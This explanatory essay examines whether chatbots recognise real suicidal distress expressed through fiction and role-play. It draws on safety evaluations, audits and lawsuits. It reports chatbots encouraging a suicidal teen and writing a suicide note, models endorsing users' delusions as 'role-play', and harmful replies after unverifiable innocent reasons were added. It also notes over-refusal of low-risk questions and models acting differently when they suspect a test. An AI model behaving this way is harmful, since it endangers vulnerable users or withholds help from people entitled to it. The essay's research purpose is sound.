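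Whether a chatbot has missed distress inside fiction can be a grey area, because people could reasonably defend its response. Suppose a user says they can't face another winter, then asks for a story about a woman with their job, on their street, who decides not to face one. The chatbot writes a sad, careful story with no usable detail about method. Someone worried only about dangerous content would have no complaint, and someone who thinks adults' fiction is their own business would approve. Someone who wants the chatbot to consider the whole conversation would say it had ignored the most important message, in which the user said they couldn't face another winter.

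Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress in requests for fiction. During the research, a friend showed Schwettmann suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. The story included a real person from the user's life, which is one of the cues that can suggest a story is about the user.

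### Noticing distress and helping anyway

Failing to notice distress is probably only part of the problem. Axios also reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A chatbot may tell a user to seek support and still supply the suicide-related story they asked for. This is some progress, since older systems were more likely to supply such material without expressing concern. Mentioning support suggests that the model noticed something, but it may have reacted only to the subject, as a crisis banner does, or it may have recognised the danger.

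Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports a similar weakness in other research. The chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

If a model misses distress, developers need to make it better at connecting a story with what the user said earlier. If it notices the distress but continues the story, they first have to decide what it should do instead, then train it to do that.

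Making the same story request twice, once after messages that reveal distress and once after ordinary ones, would be more informative than measuring the share of stories a model agrees to write. That share can't distinguish missing real distress from mistaking fiction for it, and a chatbot that refused every dark story would score perfectly but be useless to novelists. In the paired test, if the chatbot wrote the story without comment in 90% of the distressed conversations and 92% of the ordinary ones, the distress would have made almost no difference. If the figures were 20% and 92%, the chatbot would be responding to the distress while still writing most novelists' stories without comment.

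### Anthropic's scores for Claude

In December 2025 Anthropic published its own test scores for Claude. It ran the tests without Claude's system prompt, some on a single message and others on a whole conversation.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies to one message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Refusals of one harmless message | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
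| Appropriate behaviour over a whole conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Appropriate replies when continuing a troubled real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Anthropic's scores for single messages don't show how often Claude catches distress in novelists' stories or how often it turns novelists away. Opus 4.5 handled 98.6% of messages with a clear risk correctly and refused only 0.075% of harmless ones. But the harmless messages were on topics such as suicide prevention research, and Anthropic put fiction in a third group, for messages with unclear intent, which it didn't score.

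Opus 4.5's score fell to 86% over whole conversations, but the model may not have got worse as they went along. If it had an independent 1.4% chance of failing at each message, it would fail at least once in about 13% of ten-message conversations. The standard was also broader than for single messages. Anthropic checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, and whether it refused or revealed too much.

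For the last test in the table, Anthropic used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had written the replies and sometimes handled the situation badly. Anthropic had newer models continue these conversations. A model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to respond differently.

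A long role-play may put a model in a similar position. If it has written the captain's lines for an hour, the natural continuation is another one. Opus 4.5's 91% suggests that a model can often depart from what it has already written, at least when users speak openly about their struggles.

These models are now a year old. Peart and colleagues have newer results for Claude Opus 5, but they used different conversations and a different standard, so the results can't show how much Claude has improved since. OpenAI reported gains without baseline rates, so its results can't be compared either.

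### Signs that people don't state directly

The chief executive of Mpathic, a company that works with clinicians on chatbot safety, told Axios that "most people don't say 'I'm at risk' directly" but show it through subtle behaviour over time. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) also describes how training a model to be helpful can make it more likely to agree with users, which is dangerous if, for example, someone asks for help planning a diet far too low in calories.

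Requests for dark stories pose a similar difficulty. A model should help nearly everyone who asks for one, so it has few exceptions to learn from.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) reports in *JMIR Mental Health* that every model compared handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. The models also relied on formulaic replies that often didn't fit the user's situation. Such replies would be especially unhelpful to someone hiding distress behind a character, because they give the person nothing specific to respond to.

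### A harmless reason added to a request

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose models with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI designed for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, so the company was largely testing its own product. The researchers queried the models directly through the developers' interface, without system prompts or other safeguards.

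One test used ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. After each reply, the researchers sent a short follow-up that gave an innocent purpose for the request. An automated judge decided which replies were potentially harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies to the original prompt | Harmful replies after the innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% |
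| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% |

The reason resembles a claim to be writing a novel, though it wasn't a story itself, because anyone can give it and the chatbot can't check it. It hardly affected GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful replies with it, but Kimi K2's rate of harmful replies more than quadrupled. The researchers got all the rates by repeating ten prompts many times, so a different ten might produce a different ranking.

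The models did much better in another test, where the user spent several messages recasting a request as hypothetical, academic or about someone else. Nearly all their replies were safe. But the test had only two scenarios, and other researchers had described it in 2025, so developers had time to prepare their models for it.

Ash may have achieved its low rate of harmful replies by being less helpful. On low-risk questions, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, Ash gave a direct answer 27% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the three GPT-5 models. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect indiscriminate avoidance. A novelist checking a fact for a chapter would probably find it frustrating.

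### Safety filters tested on single messages

A safety classifier can score very well without having been tested on fiction. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health Crises* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a filter made by Verily, a health technology company. Eight of the paper's nine authors work for Verily and own equity in it.

They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, abuse and psychosis. They also tested the filter on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a public collection by NVIDIA. For comparison, they ran OpenAI's moderation model and an NVIDIA filter on both sets.

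| Filter | Verily's messages: sensitivity | Verily's messages: specificity | NVIDIA's messages: sensitivity | NVIDIA's messages: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

OpenAI's model has low sensitivity on Verily's messages partly because it has no labels for some of the crises that Verily included. NVIDIA's results on its own collection may overstate how well its filter works, because that collection included messages used to train the filter.

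Verily's set was also easy to classify. The 900 harmless messages concerned appointments, insurance, diet and other health matters, and Nelson and colleagues list no category for fiction or jokes. Of the crisis messages, 91% stated the risk explicitly. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on which messages were crises (kappa 0.99), whereas the researchers who sorted real tweets for O'Dea and colleagues agreed far less often. A filter that can tell a suicidal message from a question about a prescription may still be unable to classify the shipwrecked sailor example.

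The filter's specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9% on the outside messages, which makes a large difference when real crises are rare. If 2% of messages were crises, about 72% of its flags would be correct at the higher specificity, but only about 12% at the lower. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people should check the filter's alerts, because even the best filters will produce many false alarms.

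### Labels without the conversation

A filter's score also depends on whether the labels are right. Two clinicians reviewed the 794 NVIDIA messages and changed 55 of the labels, 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe. A filter that agreed with the clinicians every time would have scored only 93% against the original labels. A difference of a point or two between filters means little with that many labeling errors.

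Even careful reviewers can't correct every labeling mistake, because the evidence they need may be in another message. An annotator who sees only "I don't want to be here tomorrow" has to guess whether a student is dreading an exam. If the annotator labels it as suicidal, a model that has read the student's earlier messages about chemistry revision would be marked wrong for calling it harmless, and training on that label would teach the model to ignore those messages.

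*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) shows how extra labels can make a classifier too suspicious. Its small classifier first decides whether a prompt is safe. It can also check for 14 kinds of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak. Finding any of these changes a safe verdict to unsafe, but the checks can never change an unsafe verdict to safe.

Zaratiana and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. With both checks, the score on a set of plainly dangerous requests rose from 93.4 to 98.7. On an OpenAI test set, it fell from 73.0 to 66.9 because the checks caused more false alarms on ambiguous or borderline prompts. Evidence that a passage belongs to a novel would be most useful for clearing prompts like these, but a check that can only add reasons to flag a prompt cannot use that evidence.

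The researchers name two weaknesses to work on, which are harmless trigger words and harmful intent presented as role-play. A classifier with both weaknesses could flag a novelist for writing a murder scene and miss a dangerous request because a fictional character makes it.

### Twenty thousand real conversations with Ash

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations between Ash and its users, randomly sampled from September and December 2025. They included only users who had agreed to share their data for research.

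Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can direct a user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier can show a banner. For the audit, the researchers added a language-model judge that read each conversation four times. Psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
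| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving suicidal ideation or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but the chatbot gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The December numbers are smaller partly because the judge had to flag a conversation in at least three of its four readings. In September, one flag was enough, and the psychologists had more false alarms than they could keep reviewing.

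The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the chatbot calmed the user without mentioning a crisis line, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed.

The chatbot failed in 3 of the 80 real cases that the classifier missed, or nearly 4%. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38% because they count all 800 flagged conversations, including 456 that the classifier had already caught and 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. A rate of nearly 4% is still a good result, and it shows the value of a second layer.

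The judge might also have missed cases, so clinicians read another 600 conversations chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found suicidal ideation or self-injury in six. The judge had flagged all six, a sensitivity of 100%, and had wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. With only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

These two scores measure the judge in the audit, not the classifier that protects users. The classifier's sensitivity was lower. It caught at most 85% of the real cases that the judge had flagged, and reaching 85% would require all 456 of its flags in the table to be correct.

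The psychologists labeled whether each conversation involved suicidal ideation or self-injury, and whether the user got crisis resources. They didn't label whether the words came from a story or a joke, so the audit can't show how Ash handles fiction. People probably write less fiction in a mental health app like Ash than in a general chatbot.

One conversation comes close, however. A user had explained a private code in which shapes, symbols and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't react because the messages never mentioned self-harm, but the chatbot recognised the code and provided crisis resources. A story can hide distress in a similar way, but this user had explained the code, and someone who writes their own despair into a fictional sailor may never tell the chatbot that the feelings are theirs.

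### When the user in the test is pretending

Most of these tests depend on simulated users or invented messages. This lets researchers decide in advance whether a simulated user is in danger, which they rarely know about the writer of a real story. However, the test is valid only if the simulated user then behaves like a person in that condition.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked this for VERA-MH, a public test of chatbot safety. Most of the researchers work for Spring Health, the mental health company behind the test. They wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the person would talk about it. Three language models played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation.

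| What the clinicians rated | Result |
|---|---|
| How realistic the simulated user seemed as someone with mental health concerns | 3.43 out of 5 |
| How realistic their way of communicating was | 2.89 out of 5 |
| Whether their level of suicide risk matched the instructions | Matched in 71.6% of ratings |
| Whether their openness matched the instructions | Matched in 36.5% of ratings |

The last result matters most for fiction. There were three levels of openness, so random guessing would match about a third of the time. Most mismatches were by only one level, but the simulated users clearly had trouble being as guarded or as frank as their instructions required. Someone who hides distress in a story is guarded almost by definition, so a simulated user who reveals too much would make the chatbot's task easier than it is with a real person.

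When the clinicians disagreed with the instructions about risk, they usually thought the risk was lower. So if a chatbot responds mildly to a simulated user whose profile is labeled "high risk", the user may have failed to convey that risk.

Clinicians also commented that the simulated users tended to repeat themselves. Stamatis and colleagues cite earlier work in which even advanced models simulated users who were too agreeable. A simulated user who agrees with everything would be a poor test of how a chatbot responds when someone insists it's only a story.

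Automated judges did better than the simulated users. On a scale similar to kappa, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the main judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. However, the four judge models that Bentley and colleagues tried detected only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

In the clinicians' most common kind of disagreement, one called a chatbot's behaviour best practice and another called it potentially very harmful. An automated judge that matches their consensus will reproduce its weaknesses, which are likely to include judgments about stories of a user's own death.

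A chatbot may also behave differently if odd, repetitive messages suggest that it is being tested. It might be more careful than it would be with a real person, which would make its score too high. Or it might correctly treat the distress as pretend and continue the conversation, which a judge would mark as a missed disclosure.

Real conversations avoid this problem, which is why the Ash audit and Anthropic's test with shared conversations are useful despite their limits. Transluce's use of patterns from real chats should also make its simulated users more lifelike. But a simulated user is given the distress and the story together, as instructions, whereas a person may start a story for fun and realize partway through that their character has begun to express their own feelings.

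## Can the same words be both play and disclosure?

When the chatbot stepped out of the shipwreck story to ask about suicide, one of the user's possible answers was "I don't know, maybe a bit of both". Arguments about chatbots tend to exclude that possibility. People who want adults' fiction left alone may reason that a line belongs to the sailor, not the user. People who want the whole conversation considered may look for the moment when the user stops playing and starts to mean it. Even in the farewell letter calculation, people were counted as either in danger or only writing, although someone in danger can also be writing a serious novel.

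Child therapists have worked with this mixture for about a century, and role-players have a word for it.

### What a child says through a bear

Young children often can't describe what upsets them, or don't want to, so therapists give them dolls and toy animals and watch what they do. In the 1920s the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein treated play as a child's equivalent of an adult patient's free associations, and found hidden meaning in much of it. Anna Freud objected in 1927. If a child opened a visitor's handbag, Klein might see curiosity about whether the mother was carrying another baby. Anna Freud thought the child might just remember somebody bringing a present in a bag the day before.

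A therapist doesn't always have to decide whether a child's words are play or disclosure. In the non-directive method that Virginia Axline described in *Play Therapy* (1947), the therapist follows the child's lead and puts the feelings in the play into words. Suppose a six-year-old boy makes a small bear hide whenever the big bear comes home. The therapist might say that the small bear looks frightened and wonder aloud what would help it, without asking the boy whether he is frightened of his father. This acknowledges the boy's fear without making him admit to it if the bear stands for him, and lets the game continue if it doesn't.

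A chatbot playing the captain could likewise ask the sailor what makes tomorrow so hard to face, a reply that suits either case, as the fourth view recommends. But the therapist can leave open what the bear means partly because she will see the boy next week and can talk to the adults around him. A chatbot may never hear from the user again, so it has more reason to ask directly once the user has said something worrying about themselves.

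Play therapy seems to help children. Sue Bratton and colleagues combined 93 controlled studies in 2005 and found that treated children did better than untreated ones by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect. But this doesn't show that therapists interpret play correctly, because a child could improve even if the therapist misunderstood what the bear meant.

### Play as evidence of fact

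Researchers have also tested whether play can show what happened to a child. In one method, an interviewer starts a story with dolls and the child finishes it. Sheree Toth and colleagues reported in 1997 that maltreated preschoolers portrayed mothers more negatively in such stories than other children did. This difference between groups is much weaker evidence about any one child. For example, if 50 children in 1,000 were maltreated, and 40% of maltreated children and 10% of the others told a story about a cruel mother, 20 maltreated children and 95 others would tell it. More than four in five of the children who told it would not have been maltreated.

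Dolls can also make children's accounts less reliable. In a 2005 study, Karen Thierry and colleagues examined interviews with 178 suspected victims of sexual abuse aged 3 to 12. When asked open questions, the children gave as many details without dolls as with them. With dolls, a larger share of the details was fantastical, and the youngest children were more likely than older ones to contradict what they had said earlier.

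How adults question a child matters even more. In a 1998 experiment, Sena Garven and colleagues interviewed children aged three to six about a man who had visited their class. Children who heard only suggestive questions agreed with 17% of the false claims about him. With a second group, the interviewers also used techniques from the McMartin preschool case, a failed American abuse prosecution of the 1980s, such as praising the expected answer and inviting the child to speculate. Those children agreed with 58% of the false claims. Guidance for forensic interviewers now commonly advises against the words "pretend" and "imagine", because a child may think a game has begun and answer as part of it.

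A chatbot in a role-play does nearly everything this guidance warns against. It invites the user to imagine, rewards them for continuing, and writes half of the story. If the chatbot's captain was the first to call the voyage hopeless and the user's sailor went along with it, the sailor's despair is weak evidence about the user.

A therapist can respond to a child's fear without knowing what caused it, but a court has to establish what somebody did. A chatbot that only has to respond kindly is in the therapist's position. A company that stores a note about the user's state of mind or alerts a relative is closer to the court's position, and it needs more evidence than a line from a story.

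### Bleed

Role-players use "bleed" for feelings that pass between a player and a character. In bleed-in, the player's own life affects the character, as when a player who has had a miserable week plays the sailor as miserable too. In bleed-out, the character's experiences affect the player, who may still feel the sailor's grief after the game ends. The user in the sailor example could be experiencing either or both.

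Montola, in *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing*, interviewed 15 people who had played one of two games designed to produce bleed. One dramatised a sexual assault. The other, *The Journey*, follows starving survivors of a catastrophe. Players knew throughout that the events were invented, yet several described crying, shaking or sweating, and one nearly vomited. Almost all the players valued the experience. But a man who played a powerless father in *The Journey* cried a lot, took breaks to ease his breathing, and remained somehow afraid of another player long after the game ended.

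These were experienced players who had gone looking for intense games, so the interviews can't show how common such reactions are. They do show that people can feel real distress over something they know is fiction. They also suggest that having a word to stop the scene may not help every player, because some told Montola that leaving abruptly might have felt worse than finishing, and others stayed out of duty to the group. Many wanted to talk afterwards, so a chatbot user who ignores an offer to pause may still welcome a conversation when the scene is over.

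For *Social Conflict in Role-Playing Communities*, Bowman interviewed 30 players and organisers from the United States and Europe. She lists bleed among the causes of quarrels in their groups. For example, players who dislike each other in ordinary life may bring that dislike into the game. She warns against treating her counts as rates, because she chose experienced participants and asked open-ended questions.

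Some researchers have tried to measure bleed. Scholte Albers and de Wit, in *Bleed in Dungeons & Dragons*, randomly assigned 42 online players to create a character with a personality like their own, like their ideal self, or opposite to their own. After three months, the players rated statements about bleed on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Character's personality | Players | Bleed-in | Bleed-out |
|---|---|---|---|
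| Like the player's | 18 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| Like the player's ideal self | 13 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Opposite to the player's | 11 | 3.22 | 3.49 |

The difference between bleed-in and bleed-out was statistically significant only in the first row. The bleed-in column is more interesting for chatbots, because players whose characters were nothing like them reported about as much bleed-in as players whose characters resembled them. If that held in larger groups, a chatbot could still treat a character with the user's name and job as a warning sign, but it couldn't treat a very different character as reassurance. Someone who has never been to sea might find it easier to express their despair through a sailor because the character is so unlike them.

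The study is small, and it relies on players' memories of three months of play and on a new questionnaire whose bleed-in items were not especially consistent with one another. Scholte Albers and de Wit cite a proposal that bleed can happen without the player noticing. If so, a questionnaire would miss some of it, and so would a chatbot that asked "Is this about you?"

Two studies in *Identity Fusion between Imaginary Characters and Oneself During Moral Dilemmas* (Holmes, Zhang and Francis, 2025) also suggest that the mental quarantine Leslie described is "porous" in adults, again based on what people said about themselves. Bleed can happen without other human players. Waern's *I'm in love with someone that doesn't exist!!* draws on online posts about the computer game *Dragon Age*, in which players can court a character. Some of the people posting seemed to share their own character's feelings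 of love.

### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months messaging a Character.AI chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the television series *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised relationship. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) reports that she also accused the chatbot of encouraging him shortly before he died.

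According to the complaint, Sewell told the character that he was thinking about suicide, and the character repeatedly returned to the subject, once asking whether he had a plan. When he expressed doubts, it replied that they were no reason not to go through with it. In another exchange, published by *The New York Times*, the character responded like a frightened lover and said it wouldn't let him hurt himself. In their last conversation, he wrote that he would come home to the character, and it urged him to.

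The queen, her world and the romance as she described it were fictional. Sewell used an invented name with her, so he was partly playing too. But his suicidal thoughts were real and, by his family's account, so was his attachment to the character. A notice above the chat reminded users that everything characters say is made up, which was true of the queen's messages but didn't apply to his.

Lovers in stories often promise to come home, and the reply suited the scene. Nobody could have told from that message alone whether the boy was playing, saying goodbye, or both. But he had already spoken of suicide in much plainer words, and a system that remembered this would have had good reason to stop the romantic role-play at once, whatever he meant by the last line.

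The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She didn't have to decide whether Sewell's messages were part of a story.

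The parties agreed to settle this case before a court decided the question. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 announced the agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026), so the chatbot's role in his death remains an allegation.

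### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Months later her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Rottenberg had used ChatGPT for recipes, cover letters and puppy names, and had also given it instructions, copied from a popular Reddit post, that made it act as a therapist called Harry.

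Here only the chatbot was playing a part. Harry's name and profession were invented, but Rottenberg spoke as herself about her own sleep, medication and suicidal thoughts. When she disclosed those thoughts, the chatbot treated them as real. It called her brave and offered six steps, including seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling a crisis line. A classifier designed to detect missed disclosures might not have flagged that reply.

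The chatbot said it was a therapist but didn't act like one. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, points out that it never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide and never challenged her harsh view of herself. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said it responded to Rottenberg's requests and not to her state of mind. Whiteside would have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her human therapist, who didn't know she was suicidal. The chatbot twice refused to write a suicide note for Rottenberg, but on her third request it wrote the one she left for her parents.

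In *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, Chatterjee (2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. She does think that without it, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress, and that her daughter might still be alive. Nobody can check this, and Rottenberg might have told no one even without ChatGPT. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and told NPR that it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses in difficult moments.

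The two cases call for different precautions. The danger in Sewell's case was that his words could be mistaken for part of the romance. Rottenberg's words were plain, but the help she received was pretend. A chatbot could have recognised all her disclosures as sincere and still left her with a character who could not do a therapist's job, so checking whether her messages were fiction would have changed very little.

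### A sincere belief continued as a story

Besides treating a novelist as a patient, a model can mistake a sincere belief for fiction. If a user believes that their chatbot is alive, or that angels are sending them instructions, the model may write the next scene of the supposed story, which can look like confirmation to the user.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. They cut the transcripts into 589 stretches of up to about 20 messages. At each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and had another model score its reply. In conversations chosen because the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion, Grok 4.20 endorsed one in 62.3% of its replies, Qwen3.5-397B in about 20%, and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. Recent models varied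 similarly widely in Transluce's simulated conversations.

These rates don't show why a model goes along with a belief, but for Qwen, the researchers could read the reasoning it wrote before answering. The reasoning often justified the replies by describing the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case, a user wanted to travel the world telling the story of the chatbot's "inception" and encouraging people to honour their own AI's autonomy. According to the reasoning, the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the narrative, through the user's love. The model then replied that the journey was the mission it was born for.

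That reply gave the user no sign that it was spoken in character. The caveat appeared only in the reasoning, which users may not read. The user was also proposing to do something in the real world, which should have counted as evidence that the exchange was more than a story.

Moore and colleagues don't report how often the fiction excuse appeared, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The model also saw only a short stretch of each conversation, so it couldn't check whether the user had ever agreed to a role-play. The user may have been pretending at first and come to believe it later, in which case even the full record might not show when that changed.

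Another pair of replies shows that a model can treat a message as writing without joining in. When a user sent a lyrical love scene addressed to the chatbot, GPT-5.4 answered as the lover, while GPT-5.4 Mini called the passage beautiful and offered to continue it in the same voice or turn it into a polished poem. Mini's reply makes clear that the scene is a text someone is composing. This would suit a poet, and it would give a user who was in love with the chatbot a small, gentle correction, though it might hurt them.

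*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to safety advice once a model has accepted a user's premises. The researchers simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and 30 invented users, whose distress grew until they mentioned self-harm or harm to others. Each user appeared in two versions, one with a delusion and one without. When prompted to judge the user's distress, the models recognised it almost equally often in both versions. But in the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help in 37.2% of its replies without the delusion and 8.3% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 instead tended to intervene more when there was a delusion.

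Long runs of accepted premises were associated with fewer interventions in the delusional conversations but slightly more in the others, so agreeing with a user isn't harmful in itself. Aquilina and colleagues did not test fiction, and their figures should not be read as rates for role-play. Since role-play also consists of accepted premises, though, it would be worth running the same paired test with a role-played shipwreck in place of the delusion.

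### Does writing about one's own suicide relieve distress or rehearse the act?

If a story can express real despair, it matters how writing it affects the writer. Many people believe that putting pain into words relieves it, while others worry that imagining a death in detail makes it easier to carry out. Some evidence supports each belief, but there is almost none about people who write fiction about their own suicide.

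The case for relief is based mainly on studies of expressive writing, a method that James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall introduced in 1986. Participants write about an upsetting experience for about 15 minutes on several days. Joanne Frattaroli combined 146 randomised studies in 2006 and found an average benefit of r = 0.075, roughly equivalent to 54% of writers improving compared with 46% of the other participants. Most of the participants were not suicidal.

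Melanie Greenberg, Camille Wortman and Arthur Stone published the experiment that comes closest to testing fiction in 1996. They asked college women who had been through a trauma to write about that trauma, an invented one as if it were their own, or something trivial. A month later, both trauma groups had made fewer visits to a doctor for illness than the third group. Straight after writing, the women with the invented trauma were also less depressed than those who had described their own. So writing a made-up story may bring some of the benefit with less depression straight afterwards, at least for students writing about something other than suicide.

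The results are less encouraging for suicidal thoughts themselves. In 2002 Stephanie Kovac and Lillian Range had students write about their suicidal thoughts on several occasions, but the writing did not clearly reduce those thoughts.

The evidence for rehearsal is more indirect. In 2007 the clinical psychologist Emily Holmes and three co-authors interviewed 15 people who had been depressed and suicidal. All 15 remembered detailed mental images related to suicide from their worst periods. The memories of 15 people can't show whether the images pushed them towards acting or were only a symptom of how bad things were.

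Experiments on harmless acts show that imagination can influence behaviour. Just before the 2004 American presidential election, Lisa Libby and colleagues asked registered voters in Ohio to picture themselves voting. Of those who pictured it from an onlooker's view, 90% later said they had voted, compared with 72% of those who pictured it through their own eyes. Most novels describe characters from an onlooker's view, so the result casts some doubt on the assumption that "she" is always safer than "I". But voting is easy, most people approve of it, and these people had probably meant to vote anyway.

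Which scene a writer rehearses may matter more than whether they rehearse at all. In one treatment for nightmares, patients write down a bad dream, change it however they like, and rehearse the new version each day. Barry Krakow and colleagues tested the treatment in 2001 with 168 women who had survived sexual assault, and it reduced their nightmares. By analogy, a user who writes the heroine's death again and again may be doing something quite different from one who writes the morning after she decides to wait. A chatbot could suggest the second scene without refusing the first, but nobody has tested whether that helps.

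All of these participants also wrote or imagined alone. A chatbot adds sentences that match the story's mood and can produce a tenth version of the same scene as easily as the first. A trial of handwritten essays can't show how this affects someone who is already thinking about suicide.

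## Which mistake costs more?

A missed disclosure can end in a death. If a false alarm did nothing worse than make a novelist close a banner, a chatbot company should accept almost any number of them. But if a school or company responds to a flag by calling the police, a false alarm can put a child in a jail cell. The right response to flags therefore depends on how many of them are wrong.

### Why most flags are wrong

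In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are at risk, and that a safety classifier has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which would be very good for real conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
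| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in eight is correct (1,425 of 11,410, or 12.5%). The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of people who are not at risk, but there are so many of them that these false flags far outnumber everyone who is at risk. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Still, a flag raises the probability that someone is at risk more than 80-fold.

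The 0.15% is uncertain. It counts users whose conversations contained certain indicators, not people a clinician had found to be at risk. It leaves out anyone who only hinted at their distress, and it may include people who were in no danger, because OpenAI's detection system produces false alarms. If 0.05% of users were at risk and the system wrongly counted another 0.1%, the published figure would be the same, but only about one flag in 22 in the example would be correct.

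People planning an attack are presumably much rarer than people with suicidal thoughts. If there were ten of them among a million users, an equally good classifier would flag nine or ten, along with about 10,000 people planning nothing. Many of those 10,000 would probably be writing thrillers, playing war games or arguing about the news.

### When a flag justifies a response

A simple rule from decision theory shows when a response is worth its false alarms. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger, C_false the cost of responding when there is no danger, and C_missed the cost of failing to respond when there is. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Responding is therefore better when

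p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

The cost ratios in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost of a missed case | Respond if the probability of danger is above | What to do about a flag that is 12.5% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | 1,000 times the cost of a needless banner | 0.1% | Show the banner |
| Police visit | 5 times the cost of a needless visit | 17% | Do not send the police |

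The same flag can justify showing someone a banner without justifying sending officers to their home. A company that used one threshold for both would either withhold banners from people who might need them or send officers to thousands of people who didn't need a visit.

A ratio of five may be reasonable for a police visit, even though a death is much worse than five needless visits, because C_missed counts only the harm that the visit would have prevented. Most people who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide, and a police visit may not help those who would. It could even make things worse. Futurism reports that many readers objected to OpenAI's police referral policy because armed officers often have little training in calming a person in crisis.

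The same correction applies to the banner. If only one banner in a hundred helped a person in danger, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to 10 and the threshold would rise to 9%. A flag that is 12.5% likely to be right would still justify the banner.

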